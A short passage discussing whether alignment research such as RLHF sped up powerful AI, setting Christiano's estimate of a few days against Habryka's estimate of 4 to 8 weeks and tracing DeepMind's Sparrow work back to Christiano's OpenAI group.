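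Research can speed up the race as well. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, however well intentioned, brings catastrophic capabilities closer. RLHF is an obvious candidate, since Christiano developed it partly for safety and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days, far less than he estimated for the release of ChatGPT.

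Christiano has an obvious reason to prefer a low number, and Habryka's view implies a much higher one. Habryka put ChatGPT's impact at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of it to RLHF, which would make the research responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. To change his mind, he wanted to see RLHF teams at other organisations that did not owe their start to Christiano's group. DeepMind had trained Sparrow with RLHF before ChatGPT came out, but Geoffrey Irving, one of the people behind it, had worked with Christiano at OpenAI and led a team there that applied RLHF to language models.
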